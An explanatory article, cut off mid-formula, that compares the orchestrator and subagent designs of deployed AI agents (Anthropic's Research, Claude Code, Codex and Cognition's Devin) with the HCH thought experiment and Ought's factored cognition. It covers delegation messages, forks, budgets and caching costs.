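# Orchestrators and subagents in deployed AI agents, compared with Humans Consulting HCH

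## What HCH is, and what a system must do to resemble it

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. It describes a person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Since 2025, AI companies have sold products with a broadly similar structure, in which one AI agent receives a task, hands parts of it to other agents and assembles what they return. How closely these products resemble HCH depends on details such as how much information a helper starts with and whether it can use helpers of its own.

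An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes an action with a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats this until it has an answer. Everything it considers at one time must fit in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in March 2026 that the limit was usually around 1,000,000 tokens, and that benchmark results were often better below 200,000. An orchestrator, or lead agent, is the agent that receives the user's task, delegates parts of it and gives the final answer. A subagent is a separate run of a model, with its own context window, that another agent starts to do a delegated task. OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding product Codex in March 2026, and Willison found them very similar to the ones in Anthropic's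 Claude Code.

### The definition of HCH

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted on 29 January 2016, imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had access to the machine. Hugh is therefore in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can use the same machine to consult another copy, and so on without end. The acronym is also recursive, since its final H stands for HCH.

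In symbols, let H(Q, M) stand for the answer that a person H gives to question Q when H can put questions to M. Then:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, and nothing in it forces the consulting to stop. Whether it stops depends on how H behaves. The equation also leaves out time. Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time, and that the time a person spends waiting for an answer can't count toward their thinking time.

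Christiano's aim was to pin down what the post calls "a human's enlightened judgment": roughly, what a person would conclude with far more thought and help than anybody actually has. Nobody can build a machine that imitates a person perfectly, so Christiano also defined variants that somebody could build. The one that matters most here, HCHᴾ, puts a prediction algorithm P in the person's place:

HCHᴾ(Q) = P's prediction of H(Q, HCHᴾ)

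One algorithm now plays every person in the tree, and at each point it only has to imitate a single person who has a helper. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than P would if asked to predict the ideal HCH's answer, but to be easier to implement. Another variant, max-HCHᴬ, uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns from rewards. Its output is whatever A produces when aiming for the highest possible rating from a human who can consult max-HCHᴬ. Neither variant can be more capable than the algorithm inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ would probably match A's abilities and that HCHᴾ probably would not match P's, but he said he didn't know.

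### A finite version, worked through

Pure HCH needs an endless supply of copies. Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on Christiano's ideas, wanted something people could run, and Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gets there in stages. Let H be a human worker who has 15 minutes for a short task, and let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. The plainest procedure hands the task to one worker and returns the reply:

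f(x, n) = H(x)

That solves only what H can manage in 15 minutes. A relay does better. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. One worker starts from a blank and leaves notes, the next takes up the notes and extends them, and the last one finishes; the numbers tell each worker how many calls remain. An agent that works alone for a long time, summarises its progress whenever its context fills up and then continues from the summary has much the same shape as this relay. HCH has a different one, because there each worker can call further workers:

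f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n calls)

When n has no bound, this procedure is HCH.

Each worker sees a workspace that holds the question, any sub-questions asked so far with their answers, and eventually the reply. To limit the total number of calls, Ought attaches a budget to every workspace. A worker who asks a sub-question sets the maximum amount of their budget that it may use. The answer comes back with a record of the amount used, which is subtracted from the worker's budget.

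Ought's example task is "What is 351 * 5019?", with 300 × 5019 as one of the sub-questions. Ordinary long multiplication supplies the rest of a possible tree:

```
351 × 5019                  reply: 1,761,669
├── 300 × 5019              reply: 1,505,700
│   └── 3 × 5019            reply: 15,057
├── 50 × 5019               reply: 250,950
│   └── 5 × 5019            reply: 25,095
└── 1 × 5019                reply: 5,019
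```

Suppose the worker at the top has to compute 351 × 5019 with a budget of 8 calls, and allows up to 3 of them for 300 × 5019. The worker who gets that question asks another worker for 3 × 5019, puts two zeros on the end of the answer and replies. The worker who multiplies 3 by 5019 is never told that the original question involves 351. These two workers use 1 call each, so the top budget falls to 6. The product 50 × 5019 uses another 2 calls and 1 × 5019 uses 1, which leaves 3. The worker at the top adds the three products and replies.

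Ought treats sub-answers as arriving instantly, since otherwise the top worker's 15 minutes would cap the work of the entire tree. With real people, stopping the clock while a worker waits gives that worker extra time to think. Ought therefore preferred to stop the clock and also bring in a new worker after each sub-answer, who continues from what the workspace shows. Ought accepted that this loses anything the earlier worker had in mind but did not write down. A language model already comes close to this condition, because by default only the text in its context carries over from one run to the next.

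Ought uses the term factored cognition for breaking learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. The claim is that this works for thinking much harder than multiplication, which is easy to divide. Ought's *Factored Cognition* conveys the scale with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes, and in that time you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers appear at once. If each copy also has 100 assistants, the two layers contain 10,100 helpers, who do about 2,500 hours of work within your 15 minutes. Ought left open the question of which tasks would remain out of reach however many layers were added.

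### Strong HCH, and HCH as a target for training

In the original version, which researchers now often call weak HCH, workers communicate only in plain text. A worker who wants help with a list of a million items would have to write the whole list into the question, and no one could read it in 15 minutes. Strong HCH, a later extension, lets messages contain pointers, which are references that the receiver can open or pass along unopened. A pointer can refer to data or to an agent. In Ought's notation, a worker who sends a message to agent @1 gets back a reply and @2, a pointer to the same agent in its new state, which the worker can use to ask follow-up questions.

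Pointers change what the ideal scheme could compute. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, modelled the human as a procedure that can do any calculation whose length grows only polynomially with the question, and assumed a perfectly trained model to consult. In the proof, the human carries out one step of a computation and asks the model to do the rest. In weak HCH the whole state of the computation has to fit into the question, which restricts this strategy to problems that need a modest amount of memory (the class PSPACE). A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, gives a better strategy. The human asks narrow questions, such as which symbol stands at position j after step i, and works out the reply from a few questions about step i − 1. Only the numbers i and j now have to fit into the question, so weak HCH reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential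 time. With pointers the state can be of any size, and strong HCH reaches R, every yes-or-no problem that a computer can settle at all. Physical systems do not get anywhere near these classes, as commenters on the earlier post objected, because nobody can train the perfect model that the proofs assume. The results still show that the format of the messages greatly affects what a tree of limited workers can do in principle.

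HCH is also the target of a training method called amplification and distillation. A person H answers questions by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model X, and X then learns to predict the answers this team produces. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the hoped-for result of repeating this cycle as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

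A model trained in this way can answer without consulting anyone. The tree is used to produce training data, and Christiano and colleagues expected that the finished model would generally not work the way the tree does. Commercial products, by contrast, run a tree, or at least an orchestrator with helpers, each time a user gives them a large task.

### Two readings of the products

On a generous reading, a model that answers by questioning isolated copies of itself is HCH with a limit on the number of calls. HCHᴾ already replaces the person with a predictor, and Ought's formula already includes the limit. If one language model fills every position, the formula describes an orchestrator and its subagents.

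Some research systems fit that description closely. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains agents to delegate sub-tasks to new instances of themselves, which can start further instances, so a run can grow into a tree. At each point the model chooses whether to delegate, how to word the sub-task, and how to combine the results. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model answers each sub-question in a separate context, to keep potentially biasing material in the original question, such as a person's demographic details, from affecting the sub-answers. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) shows that recursion can exponentially reduce the context length a problem requires, compared with working in a single context. The original promise of HCH was similar, but the limit was a person's short working day rather than a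 model's small context window.

The products seem to be moving in this direction. Lumer and Paul (2026) note in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* that commercial coding agents have begun to write programs that start large numbers of subagents, and they cite Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" as the latest example. The pattern they study uses full agents, with files, code execution and planning, whereas earlier recursive systems used bare model calls. Ought's human workers also had computers, so the comparison with HCH still fits in that respect, but it is weaker because an agent with access to files can change things that other agents later read.

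The more deflationary reading begins with engineers' reasons for using subagents. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that subagents are valuable more for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context, where every token competes for attention, than for speed. Willison similarly recommends them for taking on larger tasks without using up the top-level context.

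On this view, one agent holds the user's goal and the plan, and its workers are elaborate tools. The orchestrator sends a subagent to read forty files for the same reason it would run a search command, to get a short result without the long text that led to it. If a search program returned the same paragraph, the orchestrator could use it just as well. Garg calls the essay exploratory and bases it on a single incident, so it is weak evidence of how well the practice works. It is better evidence of what a practitioner wants from a subagent, and a second opinion on a hard question does not seem to be a priority.

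The two readings overlap. In HCH, too, the person at the top doesn't have to read everything, and a parent sees only a copy's answer, not the work behind it. The readings differ in whether parent and helper could change places. In HCH they could, because the worker who multiplies 3 by 5019 has the same abilities and the same right to delegate as the worker at the top, and would have done the top job in the same way. A manager's tool has a narrower job and often fewer powers.

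### Five test questions

No one appears to have published an assessment of commercial orchestrators against HCH. Neither Christiano nor Ought wrote a checklist for such an assessment, but the definitions of HCH are precise enough to derive one from. A "node" here is any person or model that answers questions in the tree.

1. Does each node receive a self-contained question?
2. Does the same procedure answer at every node, and can it call itself?
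3. Does the parent judge the answers and combine them?
4. Do agents affect one another only through questions and answers?
5. Does each node do what a careful human would do or approve?

Documentation or a record of a run can often settle questions 1 to 4, which concern structure. Question 5 concerns safety, and answering it requires some knowledge of how the model behaves and how its developers trained it.

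HCH needs self-contained questions because each copy starts with only its question, Q. Whatever the copy needs must be in Q or, in strong HCH, accessible through a pointer in Q. A product can fail to meet this requirement in two ways. The orchestrator may send a task description that lacks facts the subagent needs, even though those facts are in the orchestrator's own context. Or the subagent may start with a copy of the orchestrator's entire conversation, which gives it the facts without anyone having had to work out what the sub-question is. Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a tutorial on building such systems with language models, suggests as an exercise that the model also see the questions further up the hierarchy. This intermediate option makes the question longer but keeps it explicit.

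The second "HCH" in "Humans Consulting HCH" means that each helper follows the same procedure as whoever consults it. Hugh consults a copy of Hugh who has the same machine. A system can limit depth and still meet this condition, because any finite version has nodes at the bottom that must answer without help. The 100 assistants in Ought's thought experiment count as one step of amplification even before they have assistants of their own. A fixed division of labour is a more serious departure from HCH. If the helpers run on a different model, follow different standing instructions, or could not delegate however large their budget, the procedure at the top is calling something other than itself.

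It matters who combines the answers because, in amplification, the parent's judgement sets the standard for a good answer. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of the model can estimate costs, forecast use and look for risks, but somebody still has to decide how much a cheaper fare is worth against a longer wait. The parent also uses judgement in choosing what to ask next. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, H sees the answer to one sub-question before asking another. Ought's tutorial observes that running sub-questions in parallel saves time but prevents later ones from building on earlier answers. Ought considered having workers write a small program in advance to merge the sub-answers, but preferred other designs because a worker who does this cannot react to a surprising reply. A system that launches all its subagents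 at once and pastes their reports together would satisfy this test only weakly.

Restricting nodes to questions and answers keeps each node's job simple to state. Ought words the instruction to a worker as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If a worker can also change something that distant parts of the tree depend on, without going through its parent, it is no longer clear what the worker should do. Ought still thought it acceptable for workers to look things up on Google or Wikipedia, as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time the task takes. Several agents editing the same files is a different case, because each agent's actions change what the others find.

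The wording "do or approve" in the last question reflects Christiano's two kinds of buildable HCH. HCHᴾ predicts what a human would do, and max-HCHᴬ seeks what a human would rate highly. Both need the human to be careful. Christiano hoped for good results when the person is "suitably prudent and wise", but he also thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer distinguishes process-based systems, in which developers supervise the individual steps of reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. An outcome-based system may still contain steps that a careful person would endorse, but its training doesn't check for them.

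A system's structure alone cannot settle whether it resembles HCH, because the formula f(x, n) works with anything in place of H. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues kept the procedure but, for convenience, replaced the human with a hand-coded algorithm that split up problems such as finding the shortest path through a graph. The model learned all five tasks with a modest amount of extra training, though the procedure involved no human judgement.

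## How Anthropic's research system handles a question

Research, a feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude, is a convenient first design to test because Anthropic has published both an account of how it works and some of its prompts. Anthropic introduced the feature in April 2025, in *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), as a way for Claude to search the web and a user's Google Workspace and answer within minutes. The engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), followed in June. Anthropic also published example prompts from the system in a public collection called its cookbook. *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (2025), the blogger ArthurChiao's July translation of the account into Chinese, includes the English text of three of them. Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), a commentary written in June, includes two of the same passages. The details below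 date from April and June 2025 unless another date is given, and the prompts running in the product may have differed from the published examples.

### One query, step by step

Anthropic's example query is to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A single agent, searching slowly one step at a time, failed to find the answer, but the multi-agent system found it by dividing up the work. Anthropic did not publish a record of the run, so the division of work described here is an illustration pieced together from the account and the prompts.

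When the query arrives, the system creates a lead agent, which begins by planning. Under the published prompt, the lead first sorts the query into one of three types. A "straightforward" query needs a single focused search. A "depth-first" query is one question that benefits from several perspectives, such as what caused the 2008 financial crisis. A "breadth-first" query splits into independent sub-questions, as the one about board members does. The lead then chooses how many subagents to use and what each will do. It saves this plan to a memory outside its context, because the system truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. The saved plan works like the notes in Ought's relay, except that the lead writes it for itself.

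The lead can't divide up the companies until it has a list of them. The prompt gives an example of this dependency for a question about tax systems in the European Union, where one subagent fetches the list of member countries before four others research a region each. Anthropic had the lead start three to five subagents in parallel, so if the list for the S&P query contains 70 companies, the lead might give 14 to each of five subagents. Each subagent could also use three or more tools at once. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time for complex queries by up to 90%.

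Each subagent works in its own context window. It plans its task, searches, opens the promising pages, and after each result considers how good the source is and what is still missing. If two sources conflict and the subagent can't reconcile them, its prompt requires it to report both versions and let the lead resolve the conflict. For example, a subagent that finds two different lists of a company's directors should return both.

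The lead reads the findings and either starts more subagents or stops. If the first batch missed three companies, the lead can start another subagent to research those three. Once it has enough information, it writes the report itself, as the prompt requires: "NEVER create a subagent to generate the final report".

The lead's report contains no citations. A separate citation agent receives the report and the source documents, and marks which documents support which statements. According to the prompt that ArthurChiao archived, the agent may not change the text, even the spacing. The system strips the citations from the cited version, compares the result with the original, and rejects the cited version if the two differ. The citation agent therefore cannot correct a wrong name on a list of directors and can only leave it uncited. No step in the published workflow sends the report back to the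 lead for repair.

### Instructions and limits

Anthropic at first let the lead write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case a subagent explored the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic concluded that every delegation needs four things:

- an objective
- an output format
- guidance on which tools and sources to use
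- clear boundaries for the task

For one of the five batches in the S&P example, the lead might request a table listing 14 named companies and their current directors. It might recommend the companies' own investor pages over news sites, and exclude executives who don't sit on the board.

Ought had worried about failures like the semiconductor one. In a large tree, each worker can act sensibly on what they see and the overall result can still be wrong, because no one sees the whole tree. One remedy Ought considered was a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into data that a worker can have other workers inspect. Anthropic's remedy was to have the lead write better questions. This relies heavily on the lead, since no other agent in the design can detect that two subagents are doing the same work.

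Other early failures concerned the amount of effort. The system started 50 subagents for simple queries, and agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. They also distracted each other with too many updates, which suggests that an early version let agents send each other messages. Because agents are bad at judging how much work a question deserves, Anthropic wrote rules for it into the prompts:

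| Kind of query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 subagents | no figure given |

The archived prompt for the lead has slightly different numbers. It requires at least one subagent even for a simple question, such as this year's tax deadline, suggests three for most queries, and sets a maximum of 20 "unless strictly necessary". One passage in the subagent's prompt allows up to 15 tool calls for a very difficult task, but a later one advises against more than ten. The system terminates a subagent that exceeds the absolute limit of 20 calls.

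These limits resemble the budgets in Ought's finite version of HCH but are less flexible. Ought's workers divide their own budgets among sub-questions, so a hard sub-question can receive far more than an easy one. In Research, each subagent sets its own budget, up to a maximum that is the same for all subagents. So when one part of a question turns out to be hard, the lead's main option is to split that part among more subagents.

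### Waiting for the batch

As of June 2025 the system ran subagents synchronously, so the lead started a batch and then waited for all of it to finish. The tool in the lead's prompt is accordingly named run_blocking_subagent. (The same prompt includes advice to analyse earlier results while waiting, which seems inconsistent with a tool that blocks.) During the wait the lead could not steer a subagent, the subagents could not coordinate, and one slow search could hold up the entire system. Suppose one of the five subagents discovers early that a single public database lists the directors of every company in the index. The other four keep opening company websites, and the lead learns of the database only when the last of them is done.

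Anthropic described these as bottlenecks and expected the gains from asynchronous execution to eventually justify the added complexity. Most of them would not count as defects in HCH. Because its agents communicate only through questions and answers, Hugh can't redirect a copy that is halfway through a question, and two copies working on different questions can't share what they've found.

Batching is more restrictive than HCH in one respect, because the lead has to write every question in a batch before seeing any of the answers, so it can adapt only between batches. The prompt partly addresses this by telling the lead to run a task first if others depend on it. On depth-first queries, the lead may also send subagents one after another, so that later ones fill the gaps that earlier ones left.

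The design seems to have lasted at least into 2026. In January, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) still described Research as a lead agent with parallel subagents. Its sample code for the pattern waits for the whole batch to finish, but is simpler than the 2025 system because it has no second round of questions. In April, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) said that the main agent in Claude Code runs subagents in the background and keeps working while results come in, but it did not describe the same change for Research. Research is still available on paid plans. Anthropic's help page, *Use research on Claude*, describes searches that build on each other and does not mention subagents.

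### Whether a subagent could delegate

The prompts are good evidence that subagents could not start subagents of their own. The lead's prompt explains how to use run_blocking_subagent, but the subagent's prompt does not mention any tool for starting an agent. The tools it names are for searching Google Drive, email and calendars, searching the web and fetching pages, running code, and submitting the findings (complete_task).

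This isn't proof, because the prompts omit the full tool definitions and let the subagent use any other tools it has. But the other tools given as examples are sources of information such as Slack, and the sample code from January 2026 gives subagents only web search and document reading. Some contrary evidence comes from the appendix to Anthropic's 2025 account, which explains that agents close to their context limit can start subagents with clean contexts and hand over to them. Anthropic presents this as a way to continue a long conversation, so it is closer to Ought's relay than to splitting up a question. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether a research subagent could do it.

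If subagents could not delegate, the whole system fits on one line. Let L be the lead, S a subagent and C the citation agent, and leave out the web and the documents that they read:

Research(Q) = C(L(Q, S))

Unlike the equation for HCH, this one does not refer to itself. L can put questions to S, but S has nobody to ask.

### The test questions applied

Research largely meets the requirement that agents affect one another only through questions and answers. Each subagent has a separate context and returns its findings to the agent that asked for them. Anthropic values this separation partly because it makes the investigations more independent, so one agent's early mistake doesn't misdirect the others. The agents do share the web and the user's documents, but the lead's prompt bars it from using tools that write, create or update anything in the user's connected apps. This shared access is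 much like Ought's workers looking things up on Wikipedia. Saving some subagent outputs to files, as Anthropic suggests, would loosen the restriction somewhat.

The system also resembles HCH in relying on the parent's judgement. The lead agent chooses the sub-questions, weighs conflicting findings, decides when to stop and writes the answer. The citation agent has no counterpart in HCH, where the reply of the person at the top is final. It reduces the lead's control over the answer only slightly, because it cannot change the wording.

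A subagent gets a self-contained question only if the lead writes one, which the four required parts make more likely. The prompt also calls for background on the user's question and on how the task contributes to the plan, so a subagent may learn more about the purpose of its work than the worker who multiplied 3 by 5019 did, though only the lead has the rest of the plan.

The design does not meet HCH's requirement that the same procedure answers at every node and can call itself. The lead and the subagents follow different standing instructions, and in Anthropic's internal evaluation they were also different models. According to its prompt, the lead is mainly there "to coordinate, guide, and synthesize", and should research a point itself only if the subagents have missed something critical or it is best placed to do so. Anthropic later described the general pattern as a hierarchy with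 a "team lead", which is a fair description of Research. The prompts come closest to HCH on straightforward queries, where the lead is told to treat its one subagent as an "equal collaborator" and give it about half of the work. But that subagent still has a different prompt and, as far as the published material shows, no helpers of its own.

The missing layer has practical consequences in the S&P example. If each company takes one search and one page fetch, a subagent with 14 companies needs 28 tool calls, but the limit is 20. A copy of Hugh in the same position would pass half of the companies to another copy. The research subagent has to stop early and return a partial list, and the lead then needs another round to complete it. The lead could have avoided this by starting ten subagents with seven companies and 14 calls each, but it would have had to estimate the work correctly before any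 subagent started. That is easy enough for a list of directors, but much harder for a question like the one about the 2008 financial crisis, where a researcher may be well into the work before discovering that one of the causes needs its own investigation.

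## What a subagent is told when it starts

A copy of Hugh shares his general knowledge but doesn't know what the asker has been doing. Suppose Hugh learns that a company keeps two sets of accounts, then asks a copy whether "the accounts" balance. The copy can't tell which set he means, so Hugh has to name it in the question. This kind of vague delegation caused the duplicated semiconductor searches in Anthropic's research system. Coding agents are more prone to this problem because the lead agent often delegates in the middle of a long conversation, after the user has made decisions that appear nowhere else.

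A self-contained question also lets someone check the answer without studying the rest of the tree.

Coding products can start a subagent in two ways. A fresh subagent gets a delegation message from its parent and some standing material, while a fork gets a copy of the parent's whole conversation.

### The contents of a fresh context

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as it stood in November 2026, a fresh subagent in Claude Code starts with:

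- its own system prompt (the standing instructions for that type of subagent) and a few details such as the working directory
- the delegation message
- the project's instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md, where users keep rules that apply to every session
- a snapshot of the repository's status in Git, the version-control system
- the full text of any "skills", or reusable instructions, that the subagent's definition preloads
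- a list of the other named agents in the session, if there are any and the subagent can message them

The subagent does not receive the conversation, the files the lead has read, the skills the lead has invoked, or the lead's automatic memory. Even when a user picks a subagent by name, the user's message goes to the lead, which writes the subagent's task from it.

The delegation message corresponds to Q, the question in HCH. The instruction files are harder to place, but they fit better as part of H, the person, because they contain information that the parent did not write into the question. Hugh's copies all share his memories, so no one has to spell those out, and a CLAUDE.md file that every agent loads provides a similar common background. In both cases, errors in the background are shared too. If the file describes the database wrongly, every agent that loads it starts with the same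 mistake, and the lead won't discover it by comparing their answers.

Two built-in subagent types, Explore (for searching code) and Plan (for research before planning), skip both the instruction files and the Git snapshot, which keeps them fast and cheap. Users can make their own subagents skip most instruction files with a setting called omitClaudeMd, which Anthropic recommends for subagents that get everything they need from the delegation message. The lead still has the project's rules when it reads the results. If the subagent needs a rule, such as an instruction to ignore the directory "vendor/", Anthropic advises restating it in the delegation message. An Explore subagent therefore starts with something quite close to a bare HCH question.

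A delegation message can be short and still sufficient because the subagent can open the project's files. A file path in the message works like a pointer in strong HCH. But many of the user's decisions exist only in the conversation, so the subagent won't have them unless the orchestrator includes them in the message.

### Forks, and what they cost

A fork in Claude Code starts with the same system prompt, tools, model and message history as its parent. It works separately and returns only its final result, so its tool calls don't fill up the parent's context. Anthropic suggests forks for tasks where any other subagent would need too much background, and for trying several approaches from the same starting point. As of November 2026, Claude can start forks on its own by default.

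Copying a long conversation would take a lot of computation without prompt caching. A provider that has already processed a text can store the intermediate results and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same text. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, a design note for a similar feature in the coding agent Qwen Code, uses this by giving every fork an identical system prompt, tool definitions and earlier messages, and putting the new task at the end.

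Suppose a user and a lead agent have used 120,000 tokens planning how to replace the date library in an invoicing program. The user has mentioned that invoices must show dates in the customer's time zone. After a careless search of the code, the lead has wrongly concluded that nothing still uses the old date parser. It now has three jobs to delegate: converting the invoice pages, converting the reminder emails, and writing tests.

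Three forks would all know about the time zones, but they would also inherit the mistake about the parser. They would have little reason to check it, because in their history it looks like something they found out themselves.

Three fresh subagents, each given a 300-token message (about 200 words), have only the information the lead passes on. If the lead leaves time zones out of the message about emails, the emails may come out wrong. But if it leaves out its conclusion about the parser, a subagent that searches the code may find the files that still use the parser. A mistake that the lead writes into a message still reaches the subagent, but without the failed search that might have exposed it.

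The two options also differ in price. The figures below are in multiples of the price of one uncached input token. They assume a cached token costs a tenth as much, and that prompts, tools and project instructions add 10,000 tokens to each fresh subagent. They leave out the agents' output, any new material they read and any charge for storing the cache. An agent normally sends its whole context again after each tool call, so a job with 20 requests is billed for the starting context 20 times.

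| Three subagents | First request of each | 20 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| Forks, no caching | 360,900 | 7,218,000 |
| Forks, with caching | 36,900 | 722,610 |
| Fresh, no caching | 30,900 | 618,000 |
| Fresh, with caching | 30,900 | 89,610 |

With caching, the forks cost only slightly more than the fresh subagents at first. Over 20 requests they cost about eight times as much, because each request a fork makes is billed for the 120,000 tokens again, though at a discount. Anthropic describes forks as cheaper when a task depends on what the parent already has in its context, because they reuse the parent's cache. On these assumptions, that is true of a 20-request job only if a fresh subagent would have to load more than about 83,000 tokens at the start, which is over two-thirds of the conversation.

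### Codex and the choice of how much to copy

In OpenAI's tools, an agent that starts a subagent can choose how much of its context to copy by setting a parameter called fork_turns. OpenAI's November 2026 documentation for its developer interface includes the standing instruction that tells the lead it can decide "how much context you want to propagate". *Codex Source Dive (III)*, an outside programmer's reading of the Codex source code, describes three settings: copy nothing, copy the last few turns, or copy everything relevant. In its example of a migration between two payment systems, a subagent that only runs a speed test would waste context on pages of notes about contracts, but one that audits the contracts may overlook what matters if it doesn't know the constraints on the migration.

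Codex appears to copy the parent's context to each subagent by default. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user reported that 360 subagents started from a long session used 2.6 times as much of the usage allowance as 352 subagents started from a new session on another machine. This was an uncontrolled comparison of two people's overnight work. Another user then checked the source code and found that full copying was the default, although Codex removed some material, such as the parent's reasoning. A subagent may therefore receive a conclusion without the reasoning that led to it. OpenAI's list of subagent settings from September 2026 has no option for changing the default, so users who want subagents to start without the parent's context have to ask for this in their instructions.

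A copied history can also confuse a subagent about its own role. In May 2026 the developers of Trellis, a toolkit that adds standing rules to coding agents, documented a case in which a forked Codex agent saw the parent's records of starting subagents. One of Trellis's rules was that an agent must wait for any subagents it had started. The fork applied this rule to itself and began waiting up to eight minutes for its own result. The developers responded by requiring subagents to start without any copied history. Codex has its own precaution, an instruction to the new agent to "use the forked history only as background context", which is reproduced in an independent guide called *Codex CLI Multi-Agent Orchestration v2*. A copy of Hugh needs no such instruction because it is given only its question.

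At the opposite extreme, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a help page from June 2026, describes an experimental Codex tool that takes a spreadsheet and starts one subagent per row. The instruction is a template with blanks, such as a request to review the component at a given path with a given owner and return four named fields. The same wording has to work for every row, so it can't rely on anything in the lead agent's context.

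The task an OpenAI lead agent gives a subagent is harder to check than one in Claude Code, which saves a transcript of each subagent's run on the user's computer. The sample output for OpenAI's developer interface shows delegation messages in encrypted form, so a developer can see that a subagent received the full history but can't read its task.

### The case for sharing everything

The best-known argument against isolated subagents comes from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) imagines asking for a clone of the video game Flappy Bird. The lead agent assigns the background with its green pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't move like the original, and the lead agent has to combine two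 parts that don't fit together.

Yan argues that sending each subagent the user's original request as well would not be enough. In a real product, the conversation has many turns, the lead has probably used tools before dividing up the work, and any detail along the way might affect what a sub-task means. Yan's first principle was therefore to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". A fork receives the full trace of everything that happened before it started.

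In Yan's next version of the example, each agent has the context of the agents before it, but the bird and background still have different visual styles because the two subagents worked at the same time and could not see each other's choices. Yan's second principle is therefore that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. A summary of Cognition's position from September 2025, *why cognition does not use multi agent systems*, adds mismatched programming interfaces and duplicated code to the likely conflicts. Forks don't prevent any of these conflicts, because they don't share new context after they start. Yan recommended using a single agent and, for very long tasks, a second model that compresses the history.

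In HCH, Hugh could solve the Flappy Bird problem by adding a round in which he asks what visual style the game should have, then including the answer in both of the later questions. This works if he can foresee that style will matter. Yan's objection is strongest when nobody can foresee what will matter. A programmer settles dozens of small points while writing code and may not notice that they were decisions. So a self-contained question is much easier to write when the subagent has to find something out than when it has to build something.

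Yan saw the same limit in Claude Code, whose subagents in June 2025 usually answered questions and wrote no code because they lacked the context for anything beyond "a well-defined question". Yan meant this as a limitation, but answering a well-defined question is also a fair description of what an HCH node does. By November 2026, however, Claude Code's subagents ran in the background by default, several at a time, and some could edit files.

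### Cognition's later position, and the case for a fresh reviewer

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was running multi-agent systems that worked, as long as only one agent did the writing and the others contributed "intelligence rather than actions". Most subagents elsewhere were still limited to reading and searching, and Yan thought they mostly resembled tool calls. The advice about context also varied more than before, because two of Cognition's patterns need opposite starting conditions.

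One is code review, where Devin writes a change and a separate agent, Devin Review, looks for bugs in it. The reviewer finds two bugs per change on average, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition found that this worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. Yan says that a reviewer without the specification has to reason backward from the code, and can question things the first agent accepted because the user asked for them, such as an insecure design. Yan also says that the reviewer has far less text to deal with, and that models make worse decisions as their context grows. Afterwards the coding agent, which knows what the user wanted, decides which reported bugs to act on.

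In the other pattern, a cheaper model consults a stronger one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". Cognition gives the stronger model a fork of the full context, because the cheaper model can't be relied on to pick out what matters. It also encourages broad questions from the cheaper model, such as "what should I do?" Such a question makes no sense without the history behind it, so it is very different from an HCH question, which has to make sense on its own.

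Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* makes a similar case for fresh reviewers. The reviewing subagent doesn't know which trade-offs the lead considered or which approaches it rejected, so it may notice problems the lead has stopped seeing. Anthropic advises against subagents when each step needs the full output of the previous one, or when two subagents would edit the same file, which is close to Yan's view.

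There is little evidence that clean contexts help. Anthropic gives no measurements, and Yan's figures cover the whole review process, without a comparison to a reviewer that had seen the coding agent's context. The reasoning is still plausible, and it fits the date-library example, where only a subagent that had not been given the lead's conclusion was likely to find the files that still used the old parser.

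When a subagent starts with a fresh context, the lead still has to know what information it lacks. Yan reports that agents tend to wrongly assume they share state with their subagents, and that leads can be too prescriptive about code they barely know. Cognition had to work on both problems specifically. A product can start every subagent with a clean context and still fail the first test question, because the lead writes as if the subagent had seen the earlier work.

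### Whether a fork is a copy of the asker

Let T be the parent's conversation so far and q the task it wants to delegate. With H as the model that answers, and leaving out any helpers of its own, the two starting conditions are:

fresh subagent: H(q)

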